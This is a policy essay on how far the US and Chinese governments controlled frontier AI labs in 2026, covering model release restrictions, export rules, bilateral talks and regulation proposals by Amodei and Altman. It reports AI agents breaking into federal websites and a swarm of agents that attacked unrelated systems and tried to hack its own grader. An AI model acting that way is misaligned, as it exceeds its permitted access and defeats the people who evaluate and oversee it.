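In August the California court struck down one of the two supply-chain designations as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The Washington appeals court upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and that reasoning could apply to any lab that keeps technical control of a model after selling access to it. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to HSF Kramer. If the ruling survives, the Pentagon will have a stronger argument for demanding full custody of the models it uses.

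Meanwhile the NSA was reportedly relying on the same company's Mythos model. "The government" did not have a single policy towards Anthropic in 2026.

### Mythos and the June order

Anthropic announced Mythos in April but, because of the model's hacking ability, gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. No official ordered the restriction. The Cairo Review argues that by imposing it, Anthropic conceded the central premise of state control, that some models are too consequential to be ordinary products. But that premise doesn't settle who should restrict such models, and a lab that restrains itself gives officials a reason not to intervene.

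In early May, CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release (RTTNews, *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements. The Commerce Department published a page about the new agreements but soon took it down, apparently because officials still disagreed about how to handle Mythos.

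On 21 May the president cancelled an Oval Office event with technology executives because he disliked the order he was due to sign there. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Newsday. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes in the version he signed on 2 June: officials cut the government's early access to 30 days, though some in the industry had pushed for 14, and gave the commerce secretary a place in the consultations.

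Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA uses the classified benchmark to determine which models the voluntary scheme covers. The order also creates a clearing house, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Officials are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools to defend themselves.

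The scheme leaves out any model that isn't good enough at hacking, even one that could design a biological virus or do AI research by itself. Officials get much more from a lab that cooperates than under Biden's rule, because they can use the model instead of reading about it, but they get nothing from a lab that declines.

The White House had not published the scheme, and several senators wrote to ask for details. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued in September that Congress needed to see the framework while drafting its own safeguards. The secrecy also makes the state's power harder to judge, because outsiders cannot check whether the written terms are as voluntary as the order promised.

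### Two interrupted releases

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent the letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days. According to press reports cited by The Cairo Review, officials became alarmed after Amazon Web Services told them about a possible way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon hosts Anthropic's models and has invested heavily in the company. Anthropic responded that the problem was limited and did not justify such a broad restriction.

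Although no other agency had to review the letter, The Cairo Review suggests that intelligence agencies and White House officials took part in the decision. It concludes that cloud providers, labs and several parts of the government improvised a decision process. If so, a few cloud companies may become unofficial regulators, since they host the models and can see how people misuse them.

On 26 June, OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It shared their names with the government and said officials had asked for the limit. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July, twelve days after OpenAI had planned to release the model widely, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

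The Center for American Progress considers this a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. That is partly right, since officials did determine when the public got GPT-5.6. But a proper licensing system has published standards, a procedure and a way to appeal. The labs had none of these, so in some ways they were worse off than licence applicants would be. The centre concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to define a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and judicial review. It fears favouritism, such as an administration secretly making one political party a "trusted partner" before an election and excluding the other.

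The centre has only indirect evidence that OpenAI acted under threat. It says OpenAI certainly noticed what had happened to Anthropic, which is plausible, but it quotes nobody at the company who gave that as the reason. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access, and these are somewhat better evidence. Two releases in one month are still a small sample from which to infer a system.

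### The September commitment and the December request

The next alarm after the events of June did not lead to firmer control. In September OpenAI confirmed that earlier in the year its AI agents had entered websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, discovered the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed.

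On 29 September, Trump and some 20 executives and investors signed a joint commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) describes its terms in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. The commitment is "morally binding" and says companies should adopt controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg said this committee would be each company's board of directors. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a breach. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, promised "consequences" but did not say what they would be.

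The commitment gives the government less control than Biden's reporting rule, which in 2024 required the labs to send their safety results to the Commerce Department. The labs now promise to send them to their own directors instead. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and said the Justice Department and the FBI would handle any regulatory issues. He also suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry, but named no members, set no timetable and gave it no powers.

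The same day, he ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. The order defines the new term as existing law defines AI, and gives his science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress. After the order, an official who talks about super intelligence may mean an ordinary chatbot, so the phrase in an agency's title or budget is not evidence that anyone there shares Aschenbrenner's forecast.

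In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had made a more intrusive request, asking OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. On 5 December the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had informed the government first and restricted access to the findings. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and they did not announce a pause.

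The summer's interventions governed who could use a finished model, while the NSA reportedly asked a lab to pause research. That request is closer to the government-led project that forecasters defined, in which officials decide when the work starts and stops. But it covered only one line of research and was apparently not an order.

### Growing power or weak power

The Cairo Review suggests that soft nationalisation may advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. Each dispute over a dangerous AI ability gives agencies a reason to seek more information about the labs and more influence over releases. In its forecast, officials would begin with reports and tests, then attach conditions to some releases, and then draw the labs into classified work with government priorities for chips and power. Formal ownership would become a serious option only if these steps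 disappointed officials or a crisis intervened. In the meantime, the labs would become like defence contractors, privately owned but dependent on the state.

Four kinds of event could speed up government control of AGI development: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major development that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. By December 2026, three of these had arguably begun. Anthropic had judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release, outside researchers had revealed old intrusions into federal websites, and the NSA was using a frontier model against foreign networks. Yet Washington responded to the intrusions with a promise from the companies. The Cairo Review thought the confusion over who decides on releases was unlikely to last through further incidents, but by early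 December it had lasted through several.

Görgen reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his account, the September commitment gave authority over the models to the labs that had failed to contain their incidents, and made self-regulation state policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also planning a joint standards body for early 2027, and Altman told employees that the labs would have to create it without the government. If Görgen is right, a government that settled for a promise after AI agents entered its websites seems unlikely to attempt a takeover, which would be far harder.

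Both accounts fit part of the record, because blocking a model and directing its development take different kinds of power. One department stopped two products worldwide with a letter, using its existing staff and legal powers, so the government has shown that it can block a release. It has not shown that it could run a development project. Supervising training at several labs would take many more specialists, a budget and probably a new law.

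The circumstances also differed. The June letter targeted one company that was already fighting the administration in court, whereas in September most of the industry was taking part in the talks. Export law gave officials a convenient tool against foreign users of a hacking model. They have no equally convenient tool against a company whose agents break into websites, only ordinary computer-crime law, which may be why Trump pointed to the FBI. The record is too short to tell which difference mattered most. GPT-5.6 is the best available test of how officials treat a lab on good terms with the White House, and in that case a request was enough.

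According to the Cairo Review, each time Washington interrupts access to an American model, customers abroad have more reason to choose Chinese open-weight models, which no American official can switch off. This could slow the process down.

### Aschenbrenner's political predictions so far

Aschenbrenner attached dates to many of his forecasts, which let Dubach check them against evidence up to 21 May 2026. Dubach found that the forecasts about computing and energy had done well, but most of the political ones were still unfulfilled or had gone into reverse. He argues that computing power and investment follow fairly regular trends, while politics depends on elections, personnel and coalitions, which are hard to predict with a single timeline.

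Dubach's cut-off date was unlucky, because Trump refused to sign the testing order that same day and the Fable restriction followed three weeks later. Dubach also mixes Aschenbrenner's advice with his predictions. For example, Aschenbrenner argued against building American AI clusters in the Gulf states, and the administration approved large chip sales there anyway. That shows officials ignored his advice, but it doesn't refute a forecast. The table covers only Aschenbrenner's political predictions, scored as of early December 2026.

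| Prediction | Date | What had happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frightening demonstration, such as AI that hacks important systems by itself | Before the Project | Mythos; OpenAI's agents entered federal websites | Met |
| Washington turns sombre and asks whether it needs an AGI Manhattan Project | Around 2026 or 2027 | A commission and several senators raised drastic options; the president chose self-policing | Partly met |
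| Labs leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party | By June 2026 | No public confirmation | Unmet on public evidence |
| A government AGI project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | None | Not yet due |
| The leading labs "voluntarily" merge | With the Project | Labs still compete but plan a joint standards body | Not yet due |
| Congress provides trillions of dollars | With the Project | No such funding | Not yet due |
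| The core researchers move to a secure site | With the Project | Some Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA | Not yet due |
| Democracies form an alliance to build superintelligence | With the Project | None | Not yet due |

The "met" score is the most damaging to his wider argument. He expected a frightening demonstration to help push the government into the Project. When real demonstrations came, the government responded with a voluntary testing scheme, an 18-day restriction and a signing ceremony. A defender could reply that he always expected a delay, and that hacked websites are mild compared with what he had in mind. If so, the demonstration he predicted has not happened yet, and the first row should also read "not yet due".

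The espionage prediction is the hardest to judge, because a successful theft might stay secret for years. Dubach thinks Aschenbrenner was right that China would narrow the gap but wrong about how. In his view, Chinese labs such as DeepSeek caught up by studying published papers and reverse-engineering American methods, at a fraction of the cost. If so, guarding American labs like military sites would not have stopped them, and the scandal that Aschenbrenner considered a likely trigger for the Project may never happen.

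Aschenbrenner also expected export controls to tighten as officials grasped what AGI meant, though he gave no clear date. Controls on chips loosened instead. The administration scrapped a broad Biden-era rule on AI chip exports in May 2025, and in January 2026 it moved sales of some advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. Controls on models did tighten, and the Fable letter was stricter than anything Biden's officials had tried. An administration convinced that AI would decide the next war would probably not have loosened chip controls while tightening those on models.

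Dubach considers Aschenbrenner partly right, seeing a milder version of the Project in the growth of defence contracts and in Stargate, which Dubach regards as a national-security partnership presented as a commercial venture. This reading is generous, because private investors are paying for Stargate and the government does not decide what its data centres train.

Five of the eight predictions come due by the end of 2028, and budget requests should give the earliest sign of a government project. The Pentagon's 2027 request for the DPA, which covers every industry, was about $30 billion. A project on Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar scale that began in 2028 would need a request to Congress many times larger, probably during 2027.

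## Expectations about China and other states

Aschenbrenner and the US-China commission both gave China as a main reason for an American AGI project. That reason is stronger if Beijing already has a project, or could quickly start one by seizing China's AI labs. Many people in Washington assume it could do so. The Cairo Review describes this assumption as partly true but mostly misleading, because the Chinese state already has so many ways to direct private companies that it has little need to own them.

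Analysts rely on official plans, the rules that companies must follow, and what officials have done to particular firms. The plans are public and detailed, but they mix instructions with slogans, and MERICS, a German research institute on China, notes that local governments short of money are joining the AI trend. Officials' actions are better evidence, although foreigners often learn of them only through anonymous sources.

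### Steering without owning

The Cairo Review calls China's approach "state steering". Developers have to register their models with regulators, who can also review a company's cybersecurity and its use of data. Officials can pass instructions through Communist Party channels or as informal "administrative guidance", so the public may never see an order.

The state also influences who gets computing power. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a survey of Chinese industrial policy, describes a National Integrated Computing Network that will pool capacity from public and private data centres. The latest five-year plan adds government purchases of computing services and a national system for monitoring and dispatching capacity. American export controls keep advanced chips scarce in China, so a lab that needs them has good reason to stay on good terms with the officials who allocate them. But RAND also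 found that the government allocates chips inefficiently, so this influence may not produce much research.

The Chinese government also invests in AI companies and buys their products. It has set up an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, and Chen (2026) describes in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist* how state money is reshaping technology investment. Chinese start-ups raised 48 per cent of the world's equity funding for AI in 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but venture funding for them has since fallen, which makes state money harder for them to refuse. In *China's AI Plus Plan Highlights Role of Government* (2025), DGA Group expects compulsory procurement pilots in Shanghai, Hangzhou and Shenzhen to bring suppliers orders for AI in health care and industrial automation.

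In 2026 Chinese officials intervened more directly. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* cites a Bloomberg report that people working on strategically important AI projects at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, need official permission to travel abroad. In April China's state planner ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. In June Beijing tightened its rules on overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data.

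The commerce ministry then called in Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on three anonymous sources, also reports that officials discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national-security crimes and restricting who could fund start-ups. In May a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed tiers for open models. Basic tools would need only a simple filing, more advanced ones would need a security review, and companies could publicly release the most sensitive ones only inside China or not at all.

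On 16 October Beijing published a draft that would put some of this into its export-control rules. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 40 technologies in the draft, 23 of which concern AI. Companies could not export 14 of the 40 and would need a licence for the other 26. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, reads the draft as requiring a licence for a model that has at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, or ranks in the top ten on a recognised leaderboard. President Biden's reporting order used the same 10²⁶ figure. The bans would cover systems that are very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping from test environments or copying themselves.

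Companies had to start registering such exports at once, before the draft became law. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this and thinks regulators want better data before they decide what to license. Six days later, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. The speed of these registrations suggests that Beijing does not intend to keep its open models inside China. The same account explained that the draft would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, the kind of use that Washington's order against Fable 5 cut off.

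Nearly all of these interventions control what can leave China, whether researchers, shares in companies or model weights. On public evidence, none involves officials telling a lab what to train or when to stop, so China's steering would not meet the forecasters' test for a government-led project.

### Why Beijing might not want to own the labs

The main argument against expecting formal seizure is that it could ruin what Beijing wants from the labs. The labs depend on a small number of young engineers, contact with foreign researchers, paying customers and freedom to try odd ideas. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalised lab could lose its best people and slow down because it answered to more officials, and might fall behind even with privileged access to state computing. It cites signs that Beijing understands this, such as the 2025 Private Economy Promotion Law and the attention that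 policy documents give to pay, job mobility and support for private firms.

A law that praises private firms does little to bind the state. The prospect of losing researchers is supposed to deter a takeover, but the travel restrictions already risk some of that loss, since ambitious researchers may prefer to work where they can attend a conference without permission. The state's reliance on private money is a stronger reason to doubt a takeover. RAND attributes most of the industry's growth to private companies, and Alibaba, ByteDance and others invest tens of billions of dollars of their own. A state that took over the labs would have to replace that spending or persuade the companies to continue it.

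The Cairo Review lists five conditions under which Beijing might consider harder measures:

- a lab becomes indispensable and resists official guidance
- a model causes a serious security or political incident
- war or an acute crisis breaks out, for instance over Taiwan
- American labs cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's
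- the leading labs escape control by using foreign computing or foreign capital

Milder versions of the last two occurred in 2026. When Mythos frightened Chinese officials, Beijing responded with talks about export limits. When Manus took foreign money, Beijing ordered the sale undone. It did not seize a lab in either case. The Cairo Review expects that in a worse crisis Beijing would still first tighten licences, place more party officials inside companies, demand access to models, ration computing power or push labs into partnerships with state-owned firms. It would turn to formal ownership only if a lab had become both central and unmanageable.

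### Does China already have a state AGI programme?

American advocates of a national project often assume that China is racing to AGI under state direction. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* makes the fullest case for this, describing AGI as a top-priority project of the party's central planners. It begins with the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which listed general AI theory among its research aims. The Beijing city government and the science ministry backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and Shanghai announced its own programme in April 2025. That month President Xi Jinping told the Politburo to seize the initiative in AI and win the advantage. *Wuhan's AI Development*,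 from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, also describes AGI as a goal that Chinese companies share with the national government.

Most other research from 2025 suggests the opposite. RAND found that officials in Beijing talk about economic and industrial uses of AI, while Washington talks about a race to AGI. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists held a meeting in the US Capitol for about 80 people from government, industry and research. According to its report, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), several speakers said that AGI plays a more limited role in Chinese investment and strategy. Participants also thought that competition between companies was driving the race more than governments were. The Wire China describes the American calls for an AGI Manhattan Project and concludes that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI.

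The main evidence for this view is the AI Plus plan, which the State Council published in August 2025. It aims to spread AI through 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. According to Sheehan's *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, the name follows the "Internet Plus" plan of 2015, and readers are meant to add a sector, as in "AI plus manufacturing". In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate between a believer and a sceptic, the sceptic jokes that the plan means AI plus anything except AGI. The sceptic also cites Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's statement that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The believer dismisses this as diplomacy meant to avoid alarming the Americans.

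Jamestown argues that Beijing wants both widespread use of AI, which brings growth and political legitimacy, and frontier research, which gives the state control of the core technology. This is plausible, and it means that AI Plus alone is not enough to settle the argument. But Jamestown's evidence does not fully support its conclusion. The Chinese term it translates as AGI literally means "general artificial intelligence", and some items on its list, such as competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui, were about applying AI in business. It admits that Xi did not use the term in 2018, and it reads his 2025 remarks as a "tacit" endorsement. It also quotes Alibaba's chief executive, who calls AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. American executives say similar things, and that does not prove Washington has an AGI programme.

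The evidence supports a modest version of the claim. The Chinese state funds some research that explicitly aims at AGI, and it supports companies that want to build AGI. There is no public sign of a unified national project, a central budget on the necessary scale or officials in charge of a frontier training run. The $8.2 billion start-up fund is less than a tenth of what private investors commit to Stargate in a year. A secret programme could exist, and participants in the Capitol meeting stressed that outsiders can see little of Chinese decision-making. But a frontier training run needs chips that China has trouble getting, which makes it harder to hide.

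Most of this research also predates Mythos. Since then Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, has called for China to develop its own Mythos, and state media have voiced similar worries about the American model. If Beijing begins a crash programme, it seems likelier to start with hacking than with AGI, because officials already understand what hacking capabilities would give them. In December 2026, the strength of Chinese companies, which have narrowed the gap, is a better argument for an American national project than a Chinese state project, since nobody has found one.

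### How each side reads the other

Chinese analysts treat the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers inside the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit national security. They can also cite a former NSA director's seat on OpenAI's board. American analysts often conclude from registration, party channels and state computing that China's labs are effectively nationalised. The Cairo Review argues that both readings are incomplete, and that the danger is that each government will mistake the other's partial controls for a military programme.

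Restrictions in one country can strengthen the case for restrictions in the other. A Chinese official may see travel permits for researchers as a way to stop rivals from poaching staff, while an American analyst may notice that a secret weapons project would begin with the same rule. In June, Washington barred all foreigners from Fable 5 because it feared misuse, including by Chinese military intelligence. From Beijing, it looked as if the Americans were keeping their best hacking tool for themselves. According to the Reuters sources, Chinese officials were already worried that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests, and within weeks they were discussing limits on their own models.

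Even an offer of talks can increase suspicion. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in an AI summit to fear that Beijing was gaining an advantage.

But misunderstanding explains only part of this. If the reports about the NSA's use of Mythos are right, Beijing's fear was well founded. The Cairo Review also finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in their country's military industry, so the American labs are, if anything, more militarised. Not every Chinese measure is a reaction to American AI, either. The October draft also covers solar panels and gene therapies, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes a consultant who sees the draft as Beijing using its growing advantage in several industries. The ministry itself cited the danger of criminals and other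 non-state groups attacking critical infrastructure.

The feedback could bring both countries closer to state control without either government planning it. An American project would be the strongest signal, and if Washington launched one to match a Chinese project that didn't exist, China could start one in response.

### The US–China talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At the May summit in Beijing, they discussed AI regulation and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that officials held the first session in September, around the time of Xi's visit to Washington.

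At the September summit, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House also announced that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel, but on the name it said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*).

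Before the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for the US and China to share methods of testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he instead told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. China's account was broader and vaguer. Xi wanted the countries to coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

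In Shenzhen Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Neither government announced a limit on training, a rule for releasing dangerous models or inspections of data centres. The contest over chips continued. Three days before the summit the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

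The Cairo Review had predicted roughly this result, with narrow understandings on incidents and catastrophic risks while the race went on. An incident channel is still worth having, because a rogue AI agent that breaks into a Chinese network could look like an American attack. But the channel gives neither government a reason to slow down, and Beijing would not learn from it whether Washington had begun a national project.

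### Britain, Europe and the middle powers

Most governments have no leading lab to nationalise. Britain comes closest because Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law. The compact would need support from Trump, who had rejected global regulation eleven days earlier. However, its central principle is close to what Xi and Bessent both endorsed in Shenzhen.

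European governments have talked more about building public capacity than about controlling private labs. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres with joint public and private funding, and compared the plan to a CERN for AI. The Commission wanted to give more European scientists and companies the means to train large models, whereas Hogarth wanted a CERN to confine dangerous research. A government that owns computing centres gains some influence over the labs that rent them. But the whole fund is about a fifth of what Stargate's investors commit in a year, so it is unlikely to make Europe the first place to develop AGI.

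Writers who predict a state takeover usually treat countries other than the United States and China as bystanders. In *AI 2027*, the US and Chinese governments are almost the only ones whose choices matter. Allied governments had no say when a US government order cut off their citizens' access to Fable 5 too.

Some middle powers have leverage, such as Taiwan through its chip factories and the Netherlands through ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that Washington consult such partners before major actions that affect AI supply chains. Other countries can at least choose their supplier. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times. But if Beijing's export licences become strict, governments that chose Chinese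 open-weight models so that the United States could not cut them off may need Beijing's permission to get the newest ones.

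## Proposals of 2026: blocking powers, equity stakes and public ownership

In 2026, countries without a leading lab worried about whose AI they would have to depend on, while Americans argued more about who should decide what the labs build and who should profit from it. National security had dominated the debate since Aschenbrenner's essay, but by the summer senators, executives and the president were also talking about jobs, dividends and seats on company boards.

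Some of the 2026 proposals would give officials power over models, such as the power to block them, which an agency can have without owning any of the company. Others would give the public shares in the companies, which can pay dividends without giving shareholders any say over training runs.

### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

Amodei asked for more government power each time he published on the subject. Anthropic's June proposals were modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Independent testers would check every model trained with more than a set amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model only on those grounds, under rules meant to prevent political favouritism. Until then Amodei had mostly supported laws that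 made labs disclose their safety procedures, because he thought legislators who acted before the dangers were clear would probably regulate the wrong things. He changed his position because he saw Mythos as evidence that the dangers had arrived.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that testing was no longer enough. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that evaluated them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet.

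He proposed three steps. Labs would first give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, as banks sometimes do for government supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He admitted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which can protect such agreements from antitrust suits, might provide that support.

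Amodei was not asking for a halt. He thought the pause campaigners wanted in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two might be very valuable. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, but Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

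On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Labs would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using one internally, accept mandatory testing, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that summarises the plan in some detail, reports that the regulator could lengthen this wait substantially.

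The last element would give the state the most power. An agency, probably CAISI, would define capability levels and the safeguards each one required. It could then block the training or deployment of any model that passed a level without those safeguards, even if nobody could identify an imminent danger. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The labs had no such process in June, when officials restricted Fable 5 and delayed GPT-5.6.

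Even this plan would not create a government-led project as the forecasters defined it. The agency could stop a training run, but the company would keep the model and decide what to do with it. The plan closely resembles the workshop's hypothetical case in which the White House can halt a company's training run but never acquires the resulting model.

thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, broadly supports the outline but doubts that several parts of it would have much force. The major labs already test their models, so a legal duty to test changes little unless someone can act on a bad result. A lab that wanted to mislead regulators could probably write a risk report that satisfied the law. The evaluators have also not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. If cooperative labs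 have this trouble, an unwilling one could make an evaluator's job very hard.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted weaker versions of some of the rules. It now waits 14 days before using a new model for research on future ones, and it postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. A government rule requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days would make the 14-day wait at least four times as long.

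### Altman's limit on superintelligence

Altman published his proposal a few hours after Amodei, in a post accompanying an article he wrote with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes his central claim that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". He and Brockman argue that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably tried to do what they wanted. They would raise the limit over time as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

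OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. The measure is precise and takes little compute, but it changes with the test text, so labs would need to agree on the same one. It is also a poor guide to what a model can do with tools, many copies of itself and a month to work. A perplexity score would be even harder to convert into a statement about how much smarter a model is than people, which is presumably why OpenAI wants to use it alongside other tests.

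The proposal is vague about the state's role. In 2023 Altman asked senators for an agency that could grant and revoke licences. He now wants a much more drastic measure, a limit on AI's intelligence. But OpenAI describes the limit as a shared industry standard, and Altman says only that "society" will have to decide how far AI should go. This fits his remark to employees that the labs would have to create their joint standards body without the government.

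There is some evidence that OpenAI means it. The company says that in September it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to work on safety and security, even though this helped its competitors. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes the company as saying it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. But the article it quotes also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Without an outside body to set the limit, OpenAI and its rivals would decide how to reconcile those two statements.

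### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its strongest firms, shape regulation to their own advantage, often by imposing costs that smaller rivals can't afford. David Sacks, the investor who was Trump's AI adviser and now co-chairs his council of science advisers, has accused Anthropic of this for more than a year. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects his statements. In October 2025 he called the company's lobbying a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for an industry regulator, which he attributed to Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected approval queues to delay models while China caught up.

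*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for pacing in September, Sacks replied that the labs did not need Washington's permission to slow down. One lab can slow down without permission, as Anthropic's delay shows, but it then falls behind the others, and labs that slow down together may face antitrust suits. Amodei answered in November that one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk, and that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology firms "as a complete solution".

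Sacks's most specific complaint is about who the rules would cover. In October he wrote that an Anthropic-drafted bill circulating in Congress would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Today's frontier models take about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times that threshold. He allowed that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for the true frontier companies. After the November essay he went further, writing that "the regulatory capture could not be more obvious", as quoted in OhmyNews' Korean article *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. Sacks also feared that a start-up that adapted a freely available model above the threshold would inherit all the obligations.

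Amodei denies any such intention and says the rules Anthropic supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. The framework Anthropic published in June gives this some support. According to The Decoder, it combined the 10²⁵ threshold with tests of a company's revenue or research spending, which would exempt most start-ups. The October bill is a separate document, so these tests don't settle the argument about it, but they suggest that a simple amendment could answer Sacks if both sides wanted one.

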